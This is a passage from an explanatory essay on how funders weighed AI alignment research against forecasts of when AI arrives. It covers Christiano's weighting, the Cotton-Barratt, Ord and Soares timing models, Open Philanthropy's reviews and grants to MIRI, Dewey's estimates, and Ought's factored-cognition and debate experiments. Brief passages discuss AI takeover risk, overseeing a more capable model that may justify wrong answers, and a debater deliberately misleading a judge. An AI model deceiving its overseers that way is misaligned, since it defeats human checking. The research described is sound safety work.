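|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosaic work | 50% | 10% | 0.18 | 1.08 |
| Foundational work | 5% | 30% | 0.25 | 0.34 |

Without the weight, foundational work has the higher expected value because late arrival is four times as likely as early arrival. Weighting early arrival by 10 makes its contribution 0.2 × 10 × 0.5 = 1.00 for prosaic work but only 0.10 for foundational work, so the total for prosaic work is three times as high.

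Prosaic work is the better choice once the weight w exceeds about 1.8, so a funder who thought Christiano's tenfold figure was five times too high would still prefer it. A higher weight also makes the forecast less important. Raising w from 1 to 10 lowers the probability of early arrival needed to favor prosaic work from about 31% to just above 4%.

The result is more sensitive to whether prosaic work succeeds. If its chance of helping in the early case falls from 50% to below 13%, foundational work is again the better choice, even with the tenfold weight. MIRI's researchers thought aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible, so they could have accepted Christiano's dates and weight and still rejected his conclusion.

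### From one hour to a budget

The formula gives the value of an hour of research, but a funder has to divide a budget. Returns also diminish within each kind of research, because the first researcher to try an idea learns more than the fortieth.

If returns to each kind of research are logarithmic, as in Cotton-Barratt's model, and V measures how productive each kind is at the same level of funding, the best split is in proportion to V. In the example, prosaic work should receive 42% of the combined funding if w = 1 and 76% if w = 10. The weight changes which kind gets the larger share, but it never reduces the other's share to zero. Where a funder's next dollar should go also depends on what others have already funded. At w = 10, it should go to prosaic work if foundational research has already received more than 24% of the combined funding, and to foundational research if it has received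 less.

Cotton-Barratt likewise suggested a portfolio of separate efforts for early and late arrival. He thought early arrival might favour making assumptions about what the AI would look like, so that researchers could solve at least some cases, while late arrival might favour a more comprehensive approach. He made this distinction a year before Christiano's essay, and it is close to the division between prosaic and foundational research.

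He also worried that people would neglect the early case for a bad reason, the fear of looking foolish. Someone who correctly gives early arrival a 1% chance and spends 20 years working on that case will look foolish 99 times out of 100.

Money also differs from hours of work in that a donor can save it for later and may earn a return in the meantime. Forethought compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It concludes that people who can work directly on preventing an AI takeover probably have the most influence in the earliest scenario, while funders probably have more in the middle one. Its main reason is that when time is short, there are too few trained people and established projects to absorb a lot of money. By this argument, the right factor for dollars is smaller than Christiano's factor of ten for hours of work.

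### Early work that attracts later work

The k/x argument assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt doubted this, so he built a second model in which work on each problem grows exponentially and 1% more work today leads to 1% more work in every later year. With logarithmic returns, that 1% adds the same amount to the chance of success whether AI arrives in 10 years or 50. The only advantage of working on the earlier problem is then that fewer people have worked on it so far, so the same effort is a bigger percentage increase. The median estimate of this factor among Cotton-Barratt's colleagues was 3, and 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which made work on the later problem about 1.5 times as valuable. He expected the truth to lie between the two models.

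A weight of 3 would still favour prosaic work in the worked example, by 0.38 to 0.27. A weight of 1 would not.

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project on the timing of work to reduce existential risk, Toby Ord argued for concentrating on growing the field. He reasoned that the further away a danger is, the less clearly people can see it, and the more likely they are to work on the wrong part of it. An AI researcher might spend a decade on a problem that turns out to be unimportant, or that ordinary AI research would have solved anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while recruiting people or improving the field's direction early could be worth ten times as much.

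Ord's factor of a tenth and Christiano's factor of ten are compatible because they measure different things. Ord compared an hour of work now with an hour later, assuming the danger was 25 to 35 years away. That estimate came from a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers. Christiano compared the value of an hour now under two different arrival dates. If AI arrives in 12 years, the problem can't be left to better-informed researchers in 2040, and a new recruit has little time to recruit anyone else. Ord's argument against doing specific research early therefore applies mainly if AI arrives late.

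Ord also acknowledged that some early research is worth doing because it attracts people. He thought a movement that stayed abstract for too long would be very hard to keep going, and that early results could give the subject academic credibility.

### Work that has to happen in order

Some research cannot go faster no matter how many people join. Ord called this serial depth and compared it to building a skyscraper, where each storey has to wait for the one below. He saw it as a reason to start some research early, but he was less certain of this than of anything else in the essay. The examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most.

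Nate Soares, who co-wrote MIRI's 2014 agenda, later argued that the delays in alignment could be far longer. In his toy model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of work. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish. If AGI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it also completes the other 900 person-years, because only 24 years remain for the 25-year pieces.

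Soares thought that observing how existing systems behave could mostly be divided among many people working at once, while finding the right concepts for thinking about minds mostly could not. He pointed out that in mathematics and physics, one generation often builds a field around slightly wrong ideas, and only people who grew up with those ideas can see how to replace them.

A 25-year theory project begun in November 2016 would finish in late 2041, five years after Christiano's window ends, so it could not help if AGI arrived within that window. If AGI arrives in 2045, the same project has to begin by 2020, and no amount of money in 2030 can make up for a late start. A funder might therefore pay for slow work first and leave faster work until later.

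In the worked example, the assumption most favorable to slow work is that a funder can postpone all prosaic work for the late case without loss, but cannot postpone any foundational work. Doing prosaic work today then adds no value in the late case. Its value at w = 10 falls from 1.08 to 1.00, still well above the 0.34 for foundational work, and the weight at which the order flips rises from 1.8 to 2.7. Serial depth is a good reason not to neglect foundational work, but in this example it does not outweigh a factor of ten.

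Soares's objection weakens the reasoning behind that factor, because the k/x formula treats research hours as interchangeable and he doubted that they were. He had tried several ways of getting people who could each lead research to work in one shared direction, and had failed. New leaders mostly pursued their own directions. If every direction took 30 years, hiring more leaders would not make the first success come sooner. A late arrival date might then allow ten times as many research hours without making the critical hours any less scarce.

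AI may be able to finish slow research that people start. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a 2025 post, argues that people could hand incomplete research agendas to AI systems once such systems can do research. Without these agendas, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. A critic replied that a half-finished theory is better than nothing, but that short timelines still make such research less useful, probably by a factor of 10, and that it takes time away from work on existing systems. In the worked example with the tenfold weight, foundational work would match prosaic work only if the prospect of a handover raised its chance of helping in the early case from 5% to 42%.

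### What "shorter-horizon" means

Prosaic alignment is a shorter-horizon bet because people would use its results sooner if AI arrives early. The research might still take a long time. Christiano described the alignment approaches of 2016 as research projects with unpredictable and possibly long timetables. A ten-year project started that year could finish just as his window for AI's arrival opened.

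Foundational research can also produce results quickly, as it did with Sawin and Demski's theorem about starting probabilities. But developing the whole theory and using it to build a working machine may take decades.

A project's duration matters because transformative AI may arrive before the project has an effect. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord calculated how much this reduces the value of writing a book, which he thought needs about five years to have an effect. He put the chance of transformative AI arriving within that time at one in five, so the book kept 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He noted that this calculation leaves out the extra value of direct work while the field is still neglected.

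That omission can matter a lot. Suppose a project is equally likely to help in either case of the worked example, but will finish too late for the early one. It loses 20% of its value without the weight and 71% if the early case is weighted tenfold, because that case then accounts for 2.0 of the 2.8 units of weighted value. A funder who accepts Christiano's weight can still support slow projects, but should be strict about whether they will finish before the early dates.

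### The window opens

Christiano's window opened in November 2026. Forecasters still disagree about when AI will transform the world, and they use different milestones. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's summary of Christiano's present view. Patel explains his own change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Two weeks later he published *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate between Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI.

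| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, if nobody slows down |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that makes AI better than any human expert | Above 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |
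| Ord (March 2026) | AI that could take over if misaligned, and that doubles the rate of scientific progress | Median of 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years |

Kokotajlo and Patel expect AI to pass these milestones well inside the window. Erdil's and Ord's medians fall a few years after it closes, and Ord still thought transformative AI was likely a decade away in a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. But Christiano claimed only a significant chance, and a median of 2038 with such a wide interval leaves plenty of probability before 2036. His claim was also vague enough to be hard to disprove. Some would say AI has already met it. A February 2026 article in *Nature* argued that the best current systems count as AGI, though Ord sets the bar higher.

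Forecasts have also changed quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in three months Kokotajlo moved his median for one milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone was an AI so useful for coding that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than give it up. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Ord cites Helen Toner's observation that before ChatGPT a "short" timeline meant something like 10 to 20 years, and that many people known for long timelines now give the same figure. A forecast as long as Christiano's window, which was short in 2016, would be considered long today.

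Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree by a factor of more than two about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. If the other numbers in the worked example stay the same, this disagreement would matter to a funder who rejects Christiano's weight, because prosaic work becomes the better choice for that funder at 31%, which falls between the two estimates of 20% and 50%. It would not matter to a funder who accepts the weight, because the threshold is then 4%, far below both estimates.

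## How Open Philanthropy compared the two kinds of research

A funder choosing between prosaic and foundational research needs some idea of how likely each is to help. In 2016 Open Philanthropy tried to judge this for MIRI's foundational research. It announced a grant to MIRI that September, over two months before Christiano's essay appeared. The next year Daniel Dewey, who led its work on technical AI safety, gave rough probabilities that the research would ever be useful.

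### Five results and a day-long meeting

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five papers and results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, which would show what an extra researcher might contribute. This also kept out older work that Christiano, one of the four technical advisers judging the research, might have helped with. The other three advisers were Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei.

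Two advisers read each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's research related to safe AI. At the end, the advisers met for a day with Dewey; Nick Beckstead, who ran the investigation; and Holden Karnofsky, the executive director.

All five results belonged to highly reliable agent design. One concerned software that installs a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe. Gödel's theorems make this difficult, because a sufficiently strong consistent logical system cannot prove its own consistency. The software therefore cannot assume that whatever its successor proves in the same logic is true. Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built a partial workaround in HOL, a logic used for computer-checked proofs.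 A version that starts with n extra assumptions can approve a successor that has n − 1, so the software can replace itself any fixed number of times.

The other four dealt with logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already knows when there is no time to work it out. For example, a sensible reasoner gives each possible value of an uncomputed digit of π a probability of about one in ten, with the ten probabilities adding up to one. This requires both respecting the logical relations between claims, since the digit cannot be both 3 and 7, and learning from patterns, since the known digits appear about equally often. "Inductive Coherence" gave an algorithm for the first task, and "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" gave one for the second when answers arrive later and later.

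Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, did not find either algorithm very interesting on its own. MIRI was interested in the incompatibility between the simplest ways of getting the two abilities. Attempts to reconcile them led to "logical induction", the last of the five results. It was still unpublished, so MIRI presented it only to Dewey and Christiano.

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked Soares to predict them. Soares published his forecasts and replies in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016). Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains the reviewers' own words on three of the papers.

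| Result | Soares's forecast for outside reviewers (bad / middling / good) | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | 25% / 65% / 10% | Impressive; about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project at once |
| "Optimal Predictors" | 40% / 35% / 25% | Very mixed |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% / 60% / 20% | Competent, but of doubtful importance |
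| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 35% / 57% / 8% | One reviewer thought a good graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two; another gave an expert a couple of weeks |
| Logical induction | None | No outside review |

The reviewers mostly found the work nontrivial but unimpressive, apart from the paper on HOL. According to Open Philanthropy, the advisers thought MIRI's reviewed output was comparable to one to three years' work by an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor, and that a student with a supervisor would have done substantially more.

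Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on agent foundations. It also tentatively thought the agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research it might support. Some advisers believed that a version of the research could be very valuable if done well.

### The 20-year finding

The advisers agreed most strongly that agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. That period ends in 2036, as does the window Christiano proposed shortly afterward.

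The advisers judged how much the research would help if AI arrives early and is prosaic. In terms of the earlier formula, they gave foundational work a low chance of helping in that case. Open Philanthropy published no estimate of how likely the case was. A donor who thought early prosaic AI unlikely, and did not give it extra weight, could agree with the advisers and still prefer foundational work.

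One adviser explained the low estimate by saying that future systems would probably reason by rules of thumb and use logic only occasionally, so the difficulties they might have in proving theorems about themselves would seldom matter. If AI did work mainly by proof, it would probably take much longer to arrive, which made the research less urgent.

One Open Philanthropy adviser cited work on a flaw in Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, as an example of better research. Q-learning systematically overestimates the rewards a program can expect, which might make a system that reasons about the world overconfident. Researchers had recently found a correction that improved the performance of deep learning systems. MIRI's papers, by contrast, mostly described what an algorithm would do given unlimited time. The adviser wanted to know whether a system that thinks for a limited time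 and then acts would behave reasonably.

Some advisers saw value in MIRI's work. One considered the HOL paper about as promising as the other safety proposals they had seen. This adviser found its assumptions about future AI somewhat less plausible than usual, but thought it had a stronger case for being relevant if those assumptions held. Another was uneasy about MIRI's approach to logical uncertainty but still wanted somebody to explore it.

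### Why MIRI received $500,000

MIRI was spending about $2 million a year. Open Philanthropy considered giving it $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers and close much of MIRI's funding gap. It decided against this mainly because it had doubts about agent foundations. It thought it could justify any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose $500,000 for one year because that best reflected its attitude.

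Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for funding MIRI at all:

- Its own assessment might be wrong. MIRI had worked on the subject for years while few others did, and few people were clearly qualified to judge it. Christiano had thought about these questions for longest among the advisers, and he tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI.
- MIRI might bring more technical people into the field, and its unusual pessimism about standard methods could help others see how those methods might fail.
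- Some of its staff were moving to the machine learning agenda. Open Philanthropy had not reviewed that agenda thoroughly, because little work on it existed yet.
- MIRI had explained the alignment problem in detail as early as 2001, and the advisers and staff generally agreed that it deserved some support for that.
- It had room to use more money at once, and its senior staff had given a great deal of time to the review.

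Several of these are reasons to support MIRI as an organisation even if agent foundations produces nothing useful, so the $500,000 does not show how much Open Philanthropy valued the research itself. Open Philanthropy's staff also had reservations unrelated to the mathematics. They thought MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of alignment, and they worried about MIRI's lack of experience with machine learning.

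Renewal after one year was likely, but Open Philanthropy expected to stop funding the research within two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for it, good results from the machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit.

The published doubts may have affected other donors. The grant was meant to raise MIRI's 2016 income from a projected $1.6–2 million to $2.1–2.5 million. With four days left in that year's fundraiser, MIRI had received only about $1.02 million from everyone else. Soares did not know why, but he worried that donors expected Open Philanthropy to cover MIRI's costs, or that they had taken something it did as a hint to give less.

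### MIRI's case

The reviewers mostly judged whether the results were hard to prove and whether they would apply to AI systems like those that existed at the time. MIRI cared more about whether anyone could trust a powerful AI without understanding how it reasoned, a question on which it also disagreed with Christiano.

Designers can understand some parts of an AI system but not others. The designers of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, understood how it searched through possible moves and how it trained, but not the reasoning inside the neural network that suggested moves. MIRI expected the first AI systems able to change the course of history to be good at predicting consequences and choosing actions accordingly. It thought that if AI development continued as usual, this ability would arise inside similarly opaque parts, along with goals that nobody had chosen. MIRI hoped to find out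 how good reasoning works, so that designers could build the ability into a part of the system they understood.

Soares did not claim that people needed this theory to build powerful AI. He would have been less worried if they did, because nobody could then build a powerful system without understanding it. Owen Cotton-Barratt was most sceptical of the argument's starting point, because he thought the first systems able to have such large effects might reason well only within limited domains, as AlphaGo does with Go.

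The point about rules of thumb did not persuade Soares either. A rule of thumb approximates some ideal method, he argued, and if the ideal method breaks down when used to reason about itself, the approximation will probably break down too. MIRI studied the problem in formal logic because that was the simplest setting, and had no plan to build an AI that worked by proving theorems. Soares agreed that research like the Q-learning correction was worthwhile. But he thought the machine learning community was well placed to do it, so MIRI would add more by working on questions that community would ignore.

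Soares traced most of his disagreement with the advisers to two questions. One was how hard it is to align a very capable system without a principled understanding of its reasoning, which he thought was much harder than they did. The other was whether basic research could change what kind of AI people build first. The 20-year finding was about whether MIRI's theory would help if deep learning had produced the AI, but Soares thought that good enough theory might lead developers to build something easier to understand.

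Soares had also warned Open Philanthropy in his forecasts not to expect much praise. He gave "Asymptotic Convergence" only an 8% chance of a good reception from outside reviewers. He correctly predicted that they would complain that MIRI ignored standard simplifications. He expected nobody to find serious technical flaws, but one reviewer found gaps in a central proof, and Jessica Taylor then published a note to fill them. The paper on HOL was the best received, though he had given it only a 10% chance of a good reception.

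Before the reviews, Eliezer Yudkowsky told Open Philanthropy that difficult mathematics was often a sign of confusion. He expected that the core of each idea that eventually made AI safe would be simple enough to explain in three paragraphs, and thought reviewers would then feel they could have come up with the ideas themselves.

If MIRI was right about this, poor reviews were weak evidence against it. Suppose a donor thinks MIRI is 50% likely to be on the right track. If it is, there is a 92% chance that outside reviewers will be unimpressed by "Asymptotic Convergence", as Soares forecast, and if not, the chance is perhaps 98%. An unimpressed review then lowers the donor's estimate only to 48%. But this also leaves the donor with no good way to find out if MIRI is on the wrong track. Open Philanthropy knew of the forecasts and saw no compelling alternative to the reviews beyond the long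 conversations it was already having.

Soares's conversations with Dewey also went badly. Partway through, Dewey wrote down what he had understood, and Soares found that it was quite different from what he had meant to convey. Soares blamed himself. A critic of MIRI thought it more likely that MIRI was working on the wrong problems. Dewey had worked with MIRI before and had spent 100 hours on its research, so if MIRI could not convince him, it had little hope of convincing the wider field.

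### Dewey's three numbers

In 2017 Dewey published his own view of highly reliable agent design. He warned that colleagues and advisers had disagreed with parts of it and that some of his estimates were very likely miscalibrated.

| Dewey's credence | Claim | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| About 20% | Highly reliable agent design would significantly help people build aligned AI around the time advanced AI becomes possible | The research reaches a high level of maturity, and people do relatively little other alignment research |
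| About 10% | The same | The research reaches a high level of maturity, and people do a reasonable amount of other alignment research |
| About 75% | Other research, especially on learning to reason from humans, is more promising | None stated |

Dewey considered 10% the relevant number for making decisions. The 10% is conditional on the research maturing. If there were a 70% chance that it never matured, for example, the overall probability of significant help would be 0.3 × 0.1, or 3%. The 10% also covers all possible arrival dates for advanced AI. Dewey thought the research was less likely to apply if advanced AI came soon, so his figure for early arrival would presumably have been lower.

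Dewey's 75% is his confidence in a comparison, not the probability that learning to reason from humans will work. The remaining 25% therefore doesn't explain the drop from 20% to 10%, and multiplying 20% by it would give 5%. Halving the estimate means Dewey expected other research to make highly reliable agent design unnecessary in about half the cases where it would have helped by itself.

His first reason for doubt was that he knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of an AI system had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in a real one. The closest example was AIXI, a definition of an ideal agent that no computer can run. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that it inspired their work, but he did not know of anyone applying it to a practical system. Much of his remaining confidence came from the possibility that advanced AI would be very different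 from the AI of 2017.

He also thought that highly reliable agent design would have won more strong advocates among AI researchers if it were very promising. His most important evidence for this was probably the opinions of the four technical advisers. He checked his reasoning against MIRI's work on decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. That work also had few advocates among philosophers, yet he believed it was very good and attributed its poor reception to social barriers and bad communication. But he had talked to a few philosophers who had examined it seriously, and their opinions supported his view, whereas he had no comparable group of AI researchers to vouch for highly reliable agent design.

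Dewey preferred the alternative of training a system to reason in steps that people had demonstrated or approved. Such a system would reach a very harmful decision only if a whole series of these steps led to it. It could also consult people whenever a situation was unfamiliar or it was unsure that they would approve. Dewey relied heavily on Christiano's writing, including an argument that the system would not need to imitate people perfectly. Even a vague understanding of people is enough to guess that they would not approve of being killed. A system that gets this much right will ask people what to do and avoid manipulating them, so they can correct its mistakes.

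He did not go above 75% because his arguments were loose and researchers had done little work on the idea. It might be much harder to align a system far more powerful than people if it learned its rules of reasoning rather than having them formally specified. Parts of highly reliable agent design, such as a theory of logical uncertainty, might also prove necessary.

Dewey then considered what a 10% chance meant for funding. He believed that most of the value of safety grants at the time came from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and its risks, and MIRI's research attracted few of them. But other funders and researchers were likely to neglect this research, and MIRI could use more money immediately, whereas many other projects also needed a lot of staff time. He concluded that MIRI was about the right size to continue producing evidence about whether its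 approach worked and to give other researchers a chance to take it up. He was ambivalent about funding its growth.

### The replies to Dewey

Soares replied that small mistakes early in a design can be very hard to undo. In the early 1970s the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and the choice was still causing security flaws decades later. He thought a serious flaw in an advanced AI would more often mean that the system failed to work, or that its builders saw it was misaligned but couldn't fix it in a reasonable time, than lead to catastrophe. MIRI hoped its theory would help with many such problems, much as probability theory helps engineers who design learning systems.

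Wei Dai suspected that Christiano's approach looked better mainly because fewer people had criticised it. He estimated that MIRI's ideas had received at least ten times as much online discussion. Christiano answered that his proposals were easier to criticise because they were concrete enough for him to write some of them as code. He added that MIRI would eventually face many of the same problems. Dai agreed that researchers should concentrate on the shared problems.

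Another reader argued that a sudden jump in AI capabilities would favour MIRI's approach, because people might have only one chance to get the design right. With gradual progress, they could test each system and learn from its failures. Dewey doubted that even a sudden jump would favour MIRI's approach, because trying to solve everything formally in advance might increase the risk. He also expected at least some informative failures before AI became extremely powerful, and developers have since learned a good deal from such failures.

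### The 2017 renewal

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. This was close to the $1.5 million it had declined to give a year earlier.

The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone so well qualified who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. Its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical on balance, but it now saw a much stronger case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how different it was from other work on AI safety.

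Open Philanthropy had also made more AI safety grants in the meantime, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach. It aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget. MIRI reported that Open Philanthropy was open to giving more, as long as other donors still supplied at least half the total.

One favourable review could help justify such a large increase because both sides had expected qualified outsiders to be unimpressed, which made it more informative than another unfavourable review would have been. It was weaker evidence about whether the result would ever make an AI system safer, which was the advisers' main doubt.

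### Averaging several judgements

From 2019 a small committee set the size of Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, staff and trusted outside advisers read material from several organisations, discussed it, and each proposed how to divide a fixed budget, with the option of saving some for later. Each grant was the average of the amounts they proposed.

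Averaging lets a few enthusiasts have a large effect. If four members want to give an organisation $1 million and a fifth wants to give $16 million, the average is $4 million. Open Philanthropy chose averaging over majority or consensus decisions to leave room for individual judgement.

| Grant to MIRI | Amount | Average per year | Who set the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 for one year | $0.5 million | Staff, after the technical review |
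| October 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | $1.25 million | Staff, aiming at half of MIRI's budget |
| 2019 | $2.65 million over two years | $1.33 million | The committee |
| 2020 | $7.70 million over two years | $3.85 million | The committee |

The 2019 grant was $2,112,500 when MIRI (2019) announced it, and Open Philanthropy added to it that November. MIRI (2020) reported that about $6.24 million of the 2020 grant came from Open Philanthropy's main funders. The rest was to come from a partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of a cryptocurrency exchange. Open Philanthropy later dropped the partnership and other funders paid that part, according to an update to MIRI's *April 2020 Newsletter* (2020).

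The 2020 grant provided nearly eight times as much money per year as the 2016 grant, but Open Philanthropy's confidence in agent foundations had not risen in proportion. In both 2019 and 2020, it said it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. MIRI had also grown. It expected the 2020 grant and the remainder of the 2019 grant to cover roughly 60% of its budget for two years, which implies spending of about $7.3 million a year, compared with $2 million in 2016.

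Open Philanthropy said that it was very unsure how to set these amounts and was not vetting the organisations as closely as it would have liked. It also said that individual donors sometimes overestimated how thorough its investigations were. The committee ended in February 2022.

### How far to trust the comparison

The four advisers had a stake in the competing approach because, as MIRI (2016) pointed out, they had all co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. One reader of Dewey's assessment compared the MIRI review with Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. By then two of the advisers worked at OpenAI, and the reader saw no sign that Open Philanthropy had consulted people similarly inclined to doubt OpenAI's approach.

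The advisers may have had reasons other than bias for their doubts. Christiano, who had the clearest stake in a rival agenda, was the most favourable to MIRI. Another commenter found it hard to think of anyone outside MIRI who knew its work better than Christiano, and noted that he had started with MIRI's approach before moving towards machine learning. The reader who raised the objection could name several others who knew the work, but some of them had since joined MIRI and might have been biased in its favour.

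A more serious weakness is that Dewey relied on the same few people's opinions to assess both approaches. He relied on the advisers to judge highly reliable agent design, and on Christiano's writing for the alternative he preferred. No panel of outside academics examined that alternative, and Dewey said that little work existed on it. In arriving at his 75%, he was therefore comparing an approach that many people had tried to criticise with one that few had.

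Outside researchers' lack of interest in foundational research is some evidence that it will not work, and means that it will attract fewer people to the field. But it also makes a grant more likely to pay for work that nobody else would do. Suppose prosaic research has a 40% chance of helping and others would do nine-tenths of it anyway, while foundational research has a 10% chance and nobody else would pay for it. If the benefit grows in proportion to the work done, funding the remaining tenth of the prosaic work adds 4 percentage points to the chance of helping, while funding the foundational work adds 10. Dewey took this into account but still preferred other safety research because it would do more to build the field.

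The best argument for giving MIRI something was that a varied portfolio protects a funder against its own mistakes. One commenter thought that even a 10% chance of being essential to a good outcome justified employing everyone available, but that would follow only if there were no better use for those people and that money. Dewey thought, more modestly, that MIRI should be large enough for the field to find out whether he had underestimated it.

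Agent foundations was a reasonable hedge against AI arriving late or needing new ideas, but a poor one against deep learning producing transformative AI by 2036 while prosaic alignment failed. The advisers thought it especially unlikely to help in that case. Soares would have disagreed, since he hoped that theory could change which kind of AI came first. A funder who doubted that it could, and who worried about deep learning producing transformative AI early, had more reason to fund several approaches to prosaic alignment.

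## Ought: testing whether hard questions can be broken into easy ones

As an alternative to MIRI's research, Dewey favored building an AI that reasons in steps people approve of. Such an AI can match other kinds of AI only if people can answer hard questions by splitting them into easy ones. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former Stanford researcher, founded the non-profit Ought in San Francisco partly to find out how often this works. Ought ran its main experiments on people, because the language models of the time could not reason well enough to take part.

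Ought studied what it called factored cognition. In a July update, Ought (2018) described this as dividing the thinking behind a difficult question among people who each handle a small piece without knowing the big picture.

### One question, four workers

One of Ought's practice questions is how many cells there are in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis*, a frog about 8 millimetres long. *What we do and why* (2019) proposes dividing the frog's volume by the volume of one of its cells. Four workers could do this as follows, using rough volumes for illustration.

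| Worker | What the worker sees | What the worker does |
|---|---|---|
| A | "How many cells are in this frog?" | Asks for the frog's volume and the volume of one cell |
| B | "What is the volume of this frog?" | Answers 50 cubic millimetres |
| C | "What is the volume of a cell in this frog?" | Answers 0.000001 cubic millimetres |
| D | The first question, with the answers from B and C | Divides 50 by 0.000001 and answers 50 million |

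B could ask for the frog's length and width, and other workers would answer those questions. B never learns that anyone was interested in cells. The questions form a tree, with the original at its root. D can be a different person from A, because D's screen shows everything A asked and was told.

A worker who can delegate questions this way can do more than the same worker alone, a gain Christiano called amplification. He planned to train a model to give the whole tree's answer in a single step. Copies of that model would then replace the workers and answer harder questions, and engineers would train the next model on those answers. In each round, a tree of models supervises a single new one, so the supervisor should remain more capable than the model it trains.

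A tree of workers can also check a system with more knowledge than any of them. Suppose a powerful model estimates that the frog has 50 billion cells. Someone who knows nothing about frogs cannot tell whether this is right. But if the estimate is too high and the model has to justify it, the justification must overstate the frog's volume, understate the cell's, or divide wrongly. A worker can catch any one of these errors without following the rest of the argument.

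Many questions do not divide so neatly. Stuhlmüller's example was a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook. A reader who gets that far has learned the necessary concepts by solving many simpler problems, and Stuhlmüller was not sure how a crowd of people with 15 minutes each could replace that experience. Yudkowsky worried that well-meaning workers might together carry out a harmful procedure that none of them understood. Ought began with the simpler question of whether a group working this way could get the right answer at all.

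### Generating answers

In late 2018 Ought held seven one-hour online sessions, each with 7 to 10 people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. In six of the sessions, participants worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. A web app called Mosaic showed each person one small question at a time, usually for 90 seconds.

The groups solved only a few of the problems they attempted. Ought (2018) reported that a question one person could answer in 5 to 10 minutes took a group at least one to two hours, longer than the session. Ought was confident that the participants could learn to answer such questions reliably with more time and practice, but doubted that the sessions had reached the hardest part of the problem. It also concluded that the 90-second limit made people frantic. Limiting how much each person could read and write, to perhaps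 400 characters, would force them to divide the work without rushing them.

Taking 12 times as long is worse than the tenfold slowdown that Christiano considered almost certainly fatal. But in his plan the tree mainly produces training data, and the trained model then answers directly, so the overhead adds work during training without necessarily slowing the finished system.

Ought also tried a looser arrangement called Relay, in which people worked one after another on mathematical programming puzzles. Each person had ten minutes and left notes for the next. Ninety-eight people signed up, made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles, and solved four.

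This is weak evidence against factored cognition. Fifteen of the puzzles received fewer than five attempts, which is less than 50 minutes of work. Some participants could not have solved the puzzles alone, and some introduced bugs that later participants inherited. Ought called all its 2018 experiments exploratory and did not treat them as substantial evidence either way.

### From answering to judging

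In March 2019 Ought switched from having people produce answers in pieces to having them judge answers in pieces. One reason was that the trees became enormous for any interesting task. Another was that checking a solution, such as a completed Sudoku, is often easier than finding one. Ought also saw no point in rebuilding the ability to produce good answers from small steps if an expert or a trained model already had it.

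The last reason concerned training. A model that learns from demonstrations will copy them imperfectly, and the demonstrations do not show which of two copies is better. A judge can decide that, and engineers can use the verdict as a reward.

Ought turned the task into a game about music album reviews. A judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts had read all of it. One gave an honest answer, and the other tried to trick the judge with a plausible wrong one. The experts could argue however they liked, but they could not misquote the review.

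The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing. Both experts answered each question, and a new judge then had to decide which answer was honest, under the same rules. A branch of the tree ended when a judge chose without asking another question.

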